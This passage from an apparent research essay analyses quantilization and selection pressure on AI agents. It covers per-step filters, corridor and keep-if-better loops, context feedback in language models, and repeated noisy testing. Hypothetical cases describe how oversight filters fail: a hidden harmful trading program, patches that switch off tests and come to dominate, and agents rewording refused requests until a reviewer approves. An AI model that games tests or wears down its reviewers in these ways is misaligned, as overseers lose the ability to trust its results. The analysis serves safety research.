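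Suppose two edits each have a base probability of 1%, and both score in the top tenth because they make the code shorter. Filtering at q = 0.1 raises the probability of each to 10%, and the probability of both from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. This 100-fold increase exceeds the 10-fold limit that the additive bound would give. An overseer who reviews the edits one at a time has no particular reason to reject either.

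A more general bound covers such cases. It follows from Taylor's argument, though Taylor did not state it. Suppose the total cost is a sum of non-negative terms, each of which depends on at most m decisions. Because the decisions are independent, selection can make any combination of m actions at most q^−m times as likely. The expected value of each term, and therefore of the sum, grows by at most a factor of q^−m. Setting m = 1 gives the additive bound, and setting m = K gives the cap for an arbitrary cost.

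| Share accepted | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 6 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 6 × 10^45 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 10^301 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10^6 | 10^1000 |

The factor doesn't depend on the length of the run, but expected harm under the base distribution does, and it can grow quickly as the run gets longer. A run of 1,000 decisions contains about 166 million groups of three. Suppose one action in 10,000 is a harmful ingredient, and any three ingredients together do one unit of harm. The expected harm under the base distribution is then about 0.00017 units per run. If every ingredient passes a top-tenth filter, the expected harm rises to about 0.17 units.

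Spending limits cover far more than three decisions. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases, each a basic item for $10 or a premium one for $20. Under the base distribution, it buys premium 20% of the time. Premium items always score in the top half, so applying a top-half filter to each purchase raises the premium share to 40%. The cost of upgrades is additive across purchases, so the average total doubles too, from $200 to $400.

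Now suppose the budget is $1,400. Exceeding it takes at least 41 premium purchases, which has a probability of about 1.3 in a million under the base distribution and about 46% with the filter. Doubling the rate of premium purchases makes an overrun roughly 350,000 times as likely, although no single purchase is unusual.

The economist Alfred Kahn described a similar pattern in 1966. Passenger trains were the only reliable way in and out of Ithaca, New York, but in good conditions travellers often took the plane, the bus or a car. None of these choices threatened the railway by itself, but together they left it without enough revenue, and the service ended.

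### The stock-trading program

Additivity fails completely in a thought experiment of Taylor's. An AI buys or sells one share of Google stock every minute, and the base distribution gives each action a 50% probability. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then runs the file as a program after a million bits. The trades happen to spell out the source code of an AI hostile to humanity.

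No trade in that sequence is more than twice as likely as it was under the base distribution. But if the harm needs all million bits to be right, a coin-flipping trader produces that file with probability 2^−1,000,000, or about one in 10^301,030, so this trader makes the harm about 10^301,030 times as likely. Assuming that harm adds up across trades would wrongly limit the increase in expected harm to a factor of two. A longer program would make the actual increase even larger.

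It doesn't follow that a quantilizer would write the program, and Taylor says that independent quantilization would not. Each minute, a 0.5-quantilizer choosing between two trades with unequal scores makes the higher-scoring one. If the score is expected profit, the file records which trades looked more profitable. For that record to be the harmful program, the profit forecasts would have to match the program's bits a million times in a row. If the program is equally likely to be any million-bit string, independent of stock prices, the chance of a match is 2^−1,000,000 however the trader chooses, including by coin flip.

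The quantilizer's guarantee does not depend on how unlikely such a match is, because it has to hold for every possible cost, including one from a computer that nobody has reason to think exists.

A match is much more plausible if someone can influence the scores. A person who fed the trader false prices every minute could dictate the file one bit at a time, and each trade would still look ordinary.

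A more common danger is harm from actions that the scorer rewards. MIRI's example is a maximizer told to make money on the stock market, which has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A trader can contribute to a crash just by selling a lot, without any secret code. A coin-flipping trader makes 600 or more sales in 1,000 minutes about once in seven billion runs, but if the score favors selling every minute, a 0.5-quantilizer sells all 1,000 times. Independent filters tend to select a harmful combination when each of its parts scores well alone, as with the premium purchases and the two code edits.

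Quantilizing the complete sequence of trades would protect against both kinds of harm. With q = 0.5, it would make any set of sequences at most twice as likely, so the program and a thousand straight sales would both remain about as improbable as before.

### Between additive and arbitrary costs

Independent quantilization usually seemed safe to Taylor. Assuming that costs are additive would justify it, but this ignores cases like the trading program. Guarding against every possible cost rules out independent quantilization. Taylor therefore asked whether an intermediate condition would allow independent quantilization, or something like it, but still forbid the trading program.

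A reply to Taylor suggested guarding only against costs that an efficient algorithm could learn. Developers could then train the cost function and the quantilizer against each other, which would be easier than searching over every conceivable cost. The restriction might well exclude the trading program, since a learner would be unlikely to discover a particular million-bit trigger. It makes the guarantee easier to achieve by covering fewer costs, but harms that no algorithm can learn to recognize can still happen.

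Another option is to look for a wider class of costs that keeps the factor of 1/q. Suppose an agent sends 100 messages, each of which might reveal the same password. The first leak does all the damage, so the cost isn't additive. If each message leaks the password with probability 0.1% under the base distribution, the chance of at least one leak is 9.5%. A top-tenth filter that accepts every leaking message raises the rate per message to 1% and the chance of at least one leak to 63%. This is about a 6.7-fold increase, below the additive bound of 10, because leaks after the first do no further damage.

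Costs with diminishing returns of this kind are submodular. *Semi-Streaming Algorithms for Submodular Maximization under Random Arrival Order* (2026) gives the standard definition, under which adding an item to a set raises the function's value by at least as much as adding it to any larger set that contains the original set. The paper also uses the known lemma that if a random subset keeps each item of a set A with probability r, its expected value is at least r times the value of A plus (1 − r) times the value of the empty set.

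This lemma implies that the 1/q factor holds for every non-negative submodular harm function, provided that adding actions never reduces the harm. The argument turns a selected run back into a base run.

1. Take a run produced by the filter. At each decision, keep its action with probability q, and otherwise replace it with a draw from the part of the base distribution that the quantilizer gave up. The result has exactly the base distribution, because the quantilizer never raised any action's probability more than 1/q-fold.
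2. The new run contains all the kept actions and possibly some other harmful ones. Its cost is therefore at least the cost of the kept actions alone.
3. By the lemma, the kept actions cost at least q times as much on average as the selected run did.

The base cost is thus at least q times the selected cost, which is the 1/q bound rearranged. The bound holds for any disaster that a single bad step can cause, however many steps there are. It can fail when harmful actions make one another worse.

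*A Unifying Hierarchy of Valuations with Complements and Substitutes* (Feige, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) defines a scale that measures this kind of interaction in auctions, where a bidder may value a left and a right shoe together far more than either alone. A function is at level k of the scale if it is the maximum of one or more simpler functions, each of which adds up non-negative values for groups of at most k items. Among functions that never fall as items are added, level 1 contains all the submodular ones, and the highest level, where k equals the number of items, contains all of them.

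The scale fits hidden harms well if we treat actions as items. The keep-or-replace argument also works at level k. All the actions in a group of k survive with probability q^k, so the expected cost rises by a factor of at most q^−k. This too is a deduction, since Feige and colleagues don't discuss quantilizers. In the purchasing example, the budget overrun is at level 41 or lower, because it happens when some group of 41 purchases is entirely premium. The bound is then 2^41, or about 2 trillion, which is very loose because the actual increase was about 350,000-fold.

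This partly answers Taylor's question. Limiting the level to, say, 3 allows some interaction between decisions and excludes the trading program, which needs a million correct bits. But the overseer would have to know the level of a cost that is assumed to be hidden.

Software testing provides some evidence about how many conditions a failure usually needs. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, and that all or nearly all failures involve at most six. A two-factor failure might occur only when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2. In a web server described by Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), a single value caused roughly 40% of failures, two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. No seven-factor failure had appeared in any of the applications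 they describe.

Harms that depend on several decisions together could dominate the total even if they are rare at baseline. Suppose 40% of an agent's hidden baseline harm comes from single decisions, 30% from pairs, 20% from groups of three and 10% from groups of six. If a filter accepts only the top half of proposals, total harm can increase at most 10-fold, and the groups of six contribute 6.4 of that 10. If it accepts only the top tenth, the limit is about 100,000-fold, nearly all of it from groups of six. If it accepts 90%, the limit is only 1.3-fold.

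The analogy is limited because the studies counted conditions within a program's inputs, which aren't the same as an agent's decisions. Failures that need many coincidences also rarely show up in ordinary use, so the records may undercount them. Selection can make those coincidences common if each part of them scores well.

Vanessa Kosoy's April 2018 work, which LessWrong's *Quantilization* index lists alongside Taylor's, adds up penalties for the situations an agent passes through instead of for its separate choices. This also allows decisions to alter later situations. The bound depends on how much more often the agent visits any situation than it would under the base policy. If the description of a situation includes the trading file so far, the completed program is a situation with its own penalty, and the method takes its full likelihood ratio into account. Kosoy's algorithm runs in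 time polynomial in the number of situations, but a file of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible contents, far too many to list.

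## Long episodes in which each accepted step shapes the next

The bound for additive costs assumes that no decision changes the options, scores or consequences of any other. Real agents break this assumption almost immediately. For example, once a coding agent deletes a file, every later command runs on a different set of files.

### Twenty steps down a corridor

An agent starts at position 0 in a corridor and acts 20 times. The base policy (the base distribution over actions in each situation) steps forward half the time and otherwise stays put. The proxy score is higher for stepping forward, so a top-half filter accepts only forward steps. The agent finishes at position 20 in an average of one in 1,048,576 runs under the base policy, and in every run with the filter.

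Suppose being at position 20 does one unit of harm and every other position is harmless. The total harm is still a sum over time, but its last term depends on all 20 moves. The filter at most doubles the probability of any single move, yet the expected harm rises by a factor of 2^20. After t moves, a filter with acceptance rate a can make a situation up to (1/a)^t times as likely as it would be without the filter.

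The increase depends on how long the effects of an action last. If the agent goes back to position 0 after every five moves, no position becomes more than 2^5 = 32 times as likely, however long the run is. Wiping a coding agent's workspace between tasks limits the increase in much the same way, provided nothing else carries over.

The filter's effect also depends on where the base policy would have gone anyway. With 40 moves and no resets, the base policy reaches position 20 in about 56% of runs, so the filter can't double the chance of getting there, and it mostly makes the agent arrive sooner.

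### Limiting how often the agent visits each state

Kosoy's quantilal policy limits this kind of growth directly. The setting is a finite Markov decision process, which has finitely many states (descriptions of the agent's situation) and actions, and a reward R(s) for each state s. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each next state.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A time discount assigns a weight to every time step, usually less to later ones, and the weights add up to 1. The visit frequency Z_π(s) is the total weight of the steps the agent spends in state s, averaged over runs. The base policy is σ, and its visit frequencies are Z_σ(s).

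Each state also has a hidden, nonnegative penalty P(s). The overseer knows only that the penalty averages at most 1 under the base policy. The quantilal policy maximizes the average reward minus η times the average penalty, where η sets how heavily the penalty counts, assuming the worst penalty consistent with that limit.

The worst penalty is easy to find. It falls entirely on the state whose visit frequency has grown by the largest factor. If that state is s, its penalty can be as high as 1/Z_σ(s), and the agent then incurs Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s) on average. The quantilal policy therefore maximizes

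Σ Z_π(s)·R(s) − η·max_s [Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)].

The second term is also the largest likelihood ratio, but taken over the states the agent visits instead of the actions it takes. If the base policy never visits some state, any visit to it makes the ratio infinite, so the quantilal policy never visits that state either.

In a nearly equivalent version, the overseer fixes a maximum ratio instead of a value for η. In the corridor, suppose the reward depends only on the final position and rises with it, and the maximum ratio is 2. The best policy then draws its final position at random from the top half of the base policy's final positions. Its average final position is 11.8, compared with 10 for the base policy and 20 for the step-by-step filter, and it reaches position 20 only about twice in 1,048,576 runs.

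To achieve this, the policy has to coordinate its moves. A policy that steps forward with the same probability every time would have to keep that probability below about 51.8% to stay within the same limit, and would average only 10.4. The quantilal policy does better because it can step forward freely in some runs and hold back in others, depending on how far it has already gone. The limit applies to the combined result of all its choices, so no single step has a fixed limit of its own.

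Kosoy proved that a quantilal policy need only depend on the current state and the time, or on the state alone if the discount shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it often has to choose at random. The algorithm for finding it requires every transition probability, and nobody has these for a coding agent's computer.

### Selecting once for the whole run

An agent can also avoid the corridor problem by selecting only once. The threshold agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there forever.

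Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that at most a fraction f of states are corrupt, meaning that their observed reward may be wrong. The proof that the agent does well is short:

1. The environment has so many good states that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states clear the threshold.
2. The chance of picking a corrupt state is therefore at most f/(1 − δ).
3. Every other state above the threshold has a true reward of at least δ, so the expected true reward is at least δ·(1 − f/(1 − δ)).
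4. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which guarantees at least (1 − √f)².

The agent's average regret (its shortfall from the best possible agent) is then at most 1 − (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. An agent that maximizes observed reward can have a regret close to 1 under the same conditions.

The argument depends first on the assumption that at least half of all states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on for every level. The agent must also be able to reach any state from any other and stay in any state it chooses. The researchers concede that the staying condition usually fails outside toy problems.

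Because the agent stays in the state it chose, a million steps there involve no more selection than one. The initial exploration is less reassuring, since in the corridor it would certainly take the agent to position 20. The regret bound concerns the long-run average, so it isn't affected by a single visit, however harmful. An irreversible disaster would violate the assumption that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

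The researchers tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles, including a corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each and a threshold of 0.8, the agent's true reward averaged 0.77, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary reward-maximizing agent. With only one good tile and the same threshold, the threshold agent's true reward was just 0.05, well below the roughly 0.45 that an idealized agent would have averaged by choosing evenly between the good tile and the corrupt one.

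The method is harder to extend to environments where the agent must keep moving. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies may not help, because many different policies can get their reward from the same corrupt state. The general version instead chooses among policies that get their rewards from separate groups of states. This version can have a much weaker guarantee, and the researchers describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

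### A hundred actions at the 99th percentile

One objection to filtering each step is that 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile of human behavior, don't add up to a 99th-percentile policy and soon take the agent outside anything humans do.

Suppose again that the scores of a person's actions are independent and standard normal. An action at the 99th percentile scores 2.33, so 100 such actions total 233, a score that ordinary behavior would match about once in 10^119 runs. A 100-action run at the 99th percentile of whole runs totals only about 23, or 0.23 per action, which is around the 59th percentile for a single action.

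Assuming that the steps are independent exaggerates the effect, because someone who is good at one step is probably good at the next. If any two of a person's scores have a correlation of 0.1, about one run in 10^12 matches the chain, and at 0.5 about one in 1,900 does. With perfect correlation, the chain would be exactly a 99th-percentile policy. The objection therefore weakens as success at each step depends less on luck and more on a stable skill.

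The second half of the objection is stronger. After many unusually good actions, the agent may be in a situation that no person has faced, where a model of human behavior can only extrapolate. The 1/q cap still applies to each action, but nobody has evidence that the model's proposals are safe in such a situation.

Some tasks are also meant to produce outcomes outside the human distribution. Humans have not cured most cancers, so an agent restricted to outcomes that human behavior commonly produces probably would not either. Chaining moderately selected actions might be a sensible compromise for such tasks, but the original guarantee would no longer apply.

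Carey ranked complete human episodes by total proxy reward, which stayed closer to the original guarantee but left little training data when q was small. The Hopper task had 3,835 demonstrations, so the quantilizer with q = 0.01 learned from about 38. The trained networks still chose their actions one at a time, so small copying errors could lead them into situations that the demonstrations didn't cover.

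### How accepted outputs change later proposals

With a language model, the proposer itself can change during a run, even without retraining. The model's proposals depend on its context, which is the text it has received and produced so far, so an accepted output that enters the context affects what the model proposes next.

Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, explain this by treating a model as a mixture of the sources that produced its training text. Earlier answers in the context are evidence about which source is writing. After accepted answers a₁ to a_k, the weight on source τ is proportional to

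p(τ)·π_τ(a₁)·…·π_τ(a_k),

where p(τ) is the source's share of the training data and π_τ(a) is its probability of producing answer a.

Suppose a careful source wrote 10% of the training data. A fixed threshold passes 80% of that source's answers and 20% of everyone else's, and passing answers look the same whoever wrote them. Each accepted answer then multiplies the odds that the careful source is the author by four.

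| Accepted answers in context | Chance that the careful source writes the next proposal | Acceptance rate | Bits for the next acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 31% | 38% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 64% | 58% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 0.5 |

By the fourth proposal, the chance of getting a careful answer has risen almost ninefold, even before the filter examines that proposal. Looking only at the current acceptance rate would miss this shift. Because more proposals pass as the context changes, four acceptances add up to 4.6 bits of selection, rather than the 7.8 bits the first acceptance rate suggests.

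The table would be the same if the 10% consisted of answers that fool the scorer instead of answers from a careful source. Three mild acceptances would then raise the share of answers that fool the scorer from 10% to 88%. Yu and colleagues warn that when the scorer is wrong, the accepted answers steer later ones toward whatever exploits it.

Their method, reward-filtered sequential best-of-n, uses this feedback deliberately:

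1. Draw an answer from the model, given the question and the accepted answers in its context.
2. Score the answer, and add it to the context if the score is at least γ.
3. After n draws, return the highest-scoring answer of all.

The threshold therefore controls only what enters the context. The final choice is still an argmax over the n answers.

Their main theorem compares the number of draws this needs with ordinary best-of-n. Let N be the number that best-of-n needs, roughly one divided by the chance that a single draw produces the best answer. Let N* be the corresponding number if all proposals came from the source most likely to produce it, and let B be the number of draws needed to collect enough accepted answers to identify that source. When N is larger than B, the new method needs about

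N* + √(B·(N − N*))

draws, ignoring logarithmic factors. If N is 10,000 and both N* and B are 100, that is about 1,100 draws instead of 10,000. When N is no larger than B, the theorem gives no advantage over best-of-n.

The theorem applies to a version that leaves the context empty until it has collected enough accepted answers. It also requires every answer above the threshold to be more likely under the best source than under any other, by at least a fixed factor. This condition fails if the scorer gives high scores to some other source's answers.

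Yu and colleagues tested the method with two small Qwen3 models on five mathematics and science benchmarks. They kept up to three recent accepted answers in the context and used thresholds from 0.90 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method consistently beat best-of-n and a version that put every answer back into the context, although on three of the benchmarks these alternatives gradually caught up as the number of draws increased.

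On MATH-500, thresholds of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97 worked about equally well, while 0.90 and 0.99 did worse. With 128 draws and a threshold of 0.97, 383 of the 500 questions ended up with three accepted answers in the context, and 26 had none. With a different scorer, accuracy fell slightly when the number of draws was large. The researchers suspect this came from over-optimizing the score.

The fixed threshold also beat a relative one that always kept the three best answers so far, especially with few draws. On a hard question the three best may all be wrong, and putting them back into the context makes the model more likely to repeat their mistakes. A fixed threshold can leave the context empty if no answer passes it.

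### Loops that keep what improves

In 2026, a popular kind of agent began to apply threshold acceptance to its own work over hundreds of steps. The agent changes some code, runs it and measures the result. If the result beats the current best, the agent keeps the change and builds the next one on it. Otherwise the agent undoes the change and proposes another, so a rejection leads to resampling rather than a veto.

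The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized the idea under the name autoresearch. Fortune (2026) reported that his agent ran 700 experiments in two days to improve the training of a small language model and found 20 improvements. If each improvement was one accepted change, the acceptance rate was 2.9%, or about 5.1 bits per acceptance and 103 bits for the run. Applying the 20 changes to a larger model cut its training time by 11%, so at least some of the gains were real.

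*TDAD* (2026) reports that a smaller loop, used to improve a tool for coding agents, accepted 4 of 15 changes and raised the share of software issues resolved from 12% to 60%. Each test used only 5 to 25 issues, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The loop also kept changes that made no difference, so the filter was somewhat milder than the acceptance rate implies.

Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, ran controlled versions of such episodes in which a language model edited a prompt for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problems. One loop kept any edit that raised the average score on a reused set of 200 problems of each kind, and it accepted an average of 9.7 of 50 edits. Another loop started from a strong prompt, drew fresh problems for each decision and accepted 12 of 100 edits.

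| Loop | Proposed | Kept | Bits per acceptance | Bits per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, as reported by Fortune | 700 | 20 | 5.1 | 103 |
| Tool improvement in *TDAD* | 15 | 4 | 1.9 | 8 |
| Hamm and Zhang, ordinary starting prompt | 50 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 23 |
| Hamm and Zhang, strong starting prompt | 100 | 12 | 3.1 | 37 |

These totals treat the acceptance rate as constant within each run and measure selection relative to what the agent would have proposed at each point. But an agent that can read the record of its failures draws its next proposal from a different distribution. It may use a rejection to work out what the test rewards, and the acceptance rate doesn't capture this adaptation.

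The same caution applies when a person approves an agent's actions. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of proposals and the agent completes 200 approved actions. If the agent draws a new proposal after each refusal without learning from it, the run involves about 15 bits of selection. If the agent drops refused actions instead, each refusal is a veto and the 15-bit figure doesn't apply. An agent that rewords a refused request until the reviewer agrees could be under much stronger selection than in either case.

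Keep-if-better loops also differ from a fixed threshold because each success raises the standard for the next change. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a ten-week run in which an agent designed an image classifier. Both the selection and the gains changed over the first 42 proposals.

| Proposals | Kept | Bits per acceptance | Total bits | Accuracy gained (percentage points) |
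|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 22.8 |
| 7–13 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 14–42 | 6 | 2.3 | 13.6 | 1.0 |

About three quarters of the selection came in the last stage, which produced only 4% of the gain. In the run's final phase, on a larger set of images, the agent kept 2 of 18 changes. Bits of selection are therefore a poor guide to how much a loop has improved. As real improvements become scarce, random variation in the scores can account for more of the accepted changes.

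Hamm and Zhang measured this directly. In the loop that started from a strong prompt, 54 of the 120 edits accepted across ten runs brought no gain on a separate test. Requiring an improvement of at least one standard error, a measure of the noise in the comparison, cut the number of accepted edits by two thirds and reduced the final gain only slightly, from 3.7 to 3.4 percentage points.

How well gains hold up on fresh tests depends partly on how much data the loop uses to decide which steps to accept. In Hamm and Zhang's loop, the measured gain was 6.8 percentage points too high when there were 10 problems of each kind and the editing model could see them. With 40 problems it was 0.8 points too high, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

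*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap in loops that edited training code and prompts on four tasks. After 300 iterations, the gains inside the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times those on separate tests. In one task, the loop lowered its error measure by 0.142 on its own test but by only 0.058 on separate text. Some of the gap would probably have appeared even without overfitting, because the separate tests were deliberately different from the loop's own. For example, a model tuned on grade-school mathematics was tested partly on science questions.

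He and colleagues also found that the number of distinct ideas behind the agents' edits fell by 50 to 70% over 500 iterations, even though the agents continued to edit different lines of code. Safdar and Saadeldin saw something similar in their agent, which built every later proposal on the current best design and never returned to a discarded branch, even when progress had stalled. They attribute most of this to the acceptance rule, because a loop that only keeps immediate improvements can't accept a worse design in order to reach a better one.

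An accepted change can also become harmful under new conditions. In Safdar and Saadeldin's run, removing a technique that randomly skips parts of the network raised accuracy by 0.46 points on the small task. When the agent moved to a larger network and a harder task, the same choice lowered accuracy by 0.60 points. The effects of two other settings reversed in the same way, and the agent rechecked them only after a person told it to.

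Judgments about proposed changes can get worse too. *Rehearse* (2026) tested a language model that predicted, before any training run, which of two changes would help. As successful changes accumulated, the accuracy of its firm verdicts fell from 82.8% to 56.9%, little better than guessing, yet it gave them just as often. The loops in the study still ran each change to measure its effect, but an overseer who relied on the predictions alone would have been filtering almost at random by the end.

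Accepted changes can also have a combined effect that doesn't show up when each is tested alone. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), an agent retested its accepted changes for a spacecraft rendezvous problem under fresh random conditions. Five mattered individually. Four others made no measurable difference alone, but removing all four made the result worse. An overseer who reviewed those four one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

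Checks meant to prevent damage are the closest parallel to the corridor. Suppose a loop tracks two skills and accepts an edit only if the average rises by at least 1 percentage point and neither skill falls by more than 5 points from its current level. An edit that lowers one skill by 5 points and raises the other by 7 passes. After 14 such edits, the average has risen by 14 points, but the first skill has fallen by 70. Hamm and Zhang prove that this can happen whenever the check compares an edit with the current version, and that comparing it with the starting version prevents this.

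In their simulations of 300 decisions with strong conflict between skills, the check against the current version let some skill fall more than 20 points below its starting level in 20 to 58% of runs. With the check against the starting version, this happened in fewer than 1% of runs. In their experiments with a real language model, the check against the current version accepted only about four edits per run, too few to show the difference.

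An overseer could easily have missed the damage in those experiments. In 13 of the 30 runs with no check on individual skills, at least one skill fell more than 20 points below its starting level while the average score was above its starting level. Later edits repaired the loss in every case, so a test of the final prompt would have found nothing wrong.

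## Filtering the same candidates again and retraining on what passes

So far, each acceptance has applied to a new decision, but an overseer can also filter the same candidates repeatedly, for example by running one batch of patches through a test suite every night and keeping whatever passes. A developer might instead retrain a model on the outputs that passed, then filter the new model's outputs with the same test. If the retrained model reproduces the kept outputs in exactly the same proportions, both procedures lead to the same distribution, because retraining only adds more of the outputs that passed.

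Repeating a filter can add nothing or multiply the selection every time, depending on whether the threshold changes and whether the test gives the same candidate the same result twice.

### A fixed bar and a consistent test

The three invented outputs from the start, A, B and C, are a useful test case. Their proxy scores are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8. C is rare, with a base probability of 2%, and the proxy badly overrates it.

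With a threshold of 0.6, A and C pass and B fails, so C makes up 3.8% of the accepted outputs. Running the same test on them again removes nothing, so C's share stays at 3.8%. A model retrained on the accepted outputs produces A about 96% of the time and C otherwise, so a second round of filtering also removes nothing.

An exact test always gives the same output the same result, whether or not that result is right, so repeating it adds no selection after the first round. If the first round accepts a fraction a of outputs, every passing output gets a likelihood ratio of 1/a, which later rounds don't change. The total KL divergence never exceeds log2(1/a) bits, however long the loop runs. A test that passes 10% of outputs applies 3.3 bits in the first round and none in the next 999. If the same test were used on a thousand separate decisions, it would apply about 3,300 bits in total.

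This result assumes that the model fits the kept outputs perfectly. A model that moves only partway toward them in each round stays under the same limit, provided its errors don't favor some passing outputs over others. But if each retraining slightly over-copies short answers, so that the odds of a short answer rise by 5% per round, those odds will be more than eleven times as high after 50 rounds. This drift comes from the retraining rather than the test, which doesn't stop it because short answers pass.

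It also assumes that retraining adds no new variation. A model trained on solutions that passed may combine them into new ones that the base distribution almost never produced. If these also pass, their likelihood ratios can be far above 1/a, so the initial acceptance rate no longer limits those ratios.

### A bar that rises with the candidates

Filtering compounds when the bar is relative to the current candidates. Keeping the top fraction q in each of k rounds leaves the top q^k of the original candidates, so twenty rounds of keeping the top half leave the top one in 1,048,576. The largest likelihood ratio of the filtered distribution to the original is q^−k, and the KL divergence is k·log2(1/q) bits.

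With the three outputs, the top half contains all of C, and A fills the remaining places. C's share doubles each round, from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, and reaches 100% in the sixth round. Selection then stops because every candidate has the same score.

Halving a fixed pool of 1,024 candidates ten times leaves only the highest-scoring one. Retraining removes this limit because the retrained model can generate new candidates for each round. A developer would need about a billion draws from the original model to collect a thousand outputs from its top 2^−20 fraction directly. Twenty rounds of drawing 2,000 outputs, keeping 1,000 and retraining on them take only 40,000 draws.

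That saving depends on how the model generalizes. If it only memorized its training examples, later rounds could not produce anything better than the best of the first 2,000 draws. To do better, the model has to learn from a thousand good outputs what the rarer, better ones look like.

Best-of-n compounds in the same way. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to imitate the winner of a best-of-n contest, so that one draw from the new model is as good as the best of n draws from the old one. Its iterative version relies on the fact that applying best-of-n M times is the same as applying best-of-n^M once. As in a knockout tournament, if each of n finalists has already beaten n − 1 others, the winner is the best of n² entrants. If one draw from the base model falls below a given level with probability u, the best of n draws does so with probability u^n, and repeating this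 M times gives u^(n^M).

Ten rounds of best-of-2 are therefore equivalent to best-of-1,024. With continuous scores, the KL in each round relative to the previous round's model is only 0.28 bits, which adds up to 2.8 bits over ten rounds. But the KL between the final model and the original is 8.6 bits, so summing the per-round values would miss two thirds of it. With top-half selection, each round adds 1 bit, and the sum over ten rounds equals the total KL of exactly 10 bits.

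Sessa and colleagues iterate with a small n because, when n is large, sampling from best-of-n takes a lot of compute and errors in estimating an output's rank matter more. They also point out that too large an n eventually over-optimizes the score. Small steps don't prevent over-optimization, because the identity gives the same distribution as a single large n, but they let a developer stop partway. With finitely many possible answers, the loop ends at the top-scoring ones, consistent with the limit that Yang and colleagues proved.

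### A test that can change its verdict

Many real tests are noisy. A person rating the same answer twice may disagree with the first rating, and a software test may fail at random. Suppose output x passes with probability a(x), independently each time. After k filters, its weight is proportional to

p₀(x)·a(x)^k,

where p₀ is the base distribution. As k grows, the outputs most likely to pass take over, even if their advantage in any one test is tiny.

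Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) show in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* that accepted samples have the distribution that KL-regularized training would produce if the reward were the logarithm of the acceptance probability. Under a fixed test, k rounds multiply this reward by k. For an exact test, the reward is either 0 or minus infinity, and multiplying by k changes neither. For a noisy test, it is a finite negative number, so differences in reward between outputs grow with each round.

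The table shows C's share of the outputs under three rules. In the noisy case, each output passes with a probability equal to its proxy score.

| Repeated rule | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.6 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Top half | 4% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy test | 3% | 6% | 13% | 97% |

Repeating a filter can also help when its mistakes are random. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) models a verifier that accepts every correct answer and a constant share of wrong ones. If 20% of answers are correct and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong ones, 83% of accepted answers are correct. Checking the accepted answers again leaves that figure at 83% if the verifier always makes the same mistake on the same answer, but raises it to 99% if its mistakes are independent from one check to the next.

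The danger is greatest when flawed outputs pass more reliably than sound ones. Suppose an agent proposes patches and an unreliable test suite fails 10% of sound patches at random each time it runs. One patch in a million switches the tests off, so it always passes. After k filters, a fraction 0.9^k of the sound patches remains. This fraction falls to one in a million after about 131 filters, when the two kinds of patch are equally common.

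| Filters | Share of survivors that switch the tests off |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 50 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 131 | 50% |
| 150 | 88% |
| 200 | 99.9% |

For any such pair, the crossover comes after

log(p_sound/p_flawed) / log(a_flawed/a_sound)

filters, where p is the initial share and a is the probability of passing. If sound patches pass 99% of the time, it takes about 1,375 filters. A better test suite therefore delays the takeover tenfold here but doesn't prevent it. At 90%, making the flaw a thousand times as common, one in a thousand, shortens the wait only from 131 filters to about 66.

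An overseer who watched only the acceptance rate would see about 90% of patches pass in each of the first hundred rounds, then a gradual rise towards 100%. The model would appear to be getting better at writing patches.

The example assumes that all sound patches are equally likely to fail at random. If one sound patch in a thousand never triggers the unreliable test, those patches also pass every time. They start out a thousand times as common as the patches that switch the tests off, and they stay that way, so the flaw levels off at 0.1% of survivors. How far the flaw spreads depends on how it compares with the most reliable sound outputs, so the average pass rate across all sound outputs can be misleading.

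The acceptance rate also stops being a good measure of selection when a test is noisy. After 50 filters that each accept 90%, the log2(1/a) rule gives 7.6 bits, but the actual KL between the survivors and the base distribution is only about 0.001 bits, because nearly all the rejections removed sound patches at random. The rule gives the exact KL only when the test is noise-free; here it gives an upper limit.

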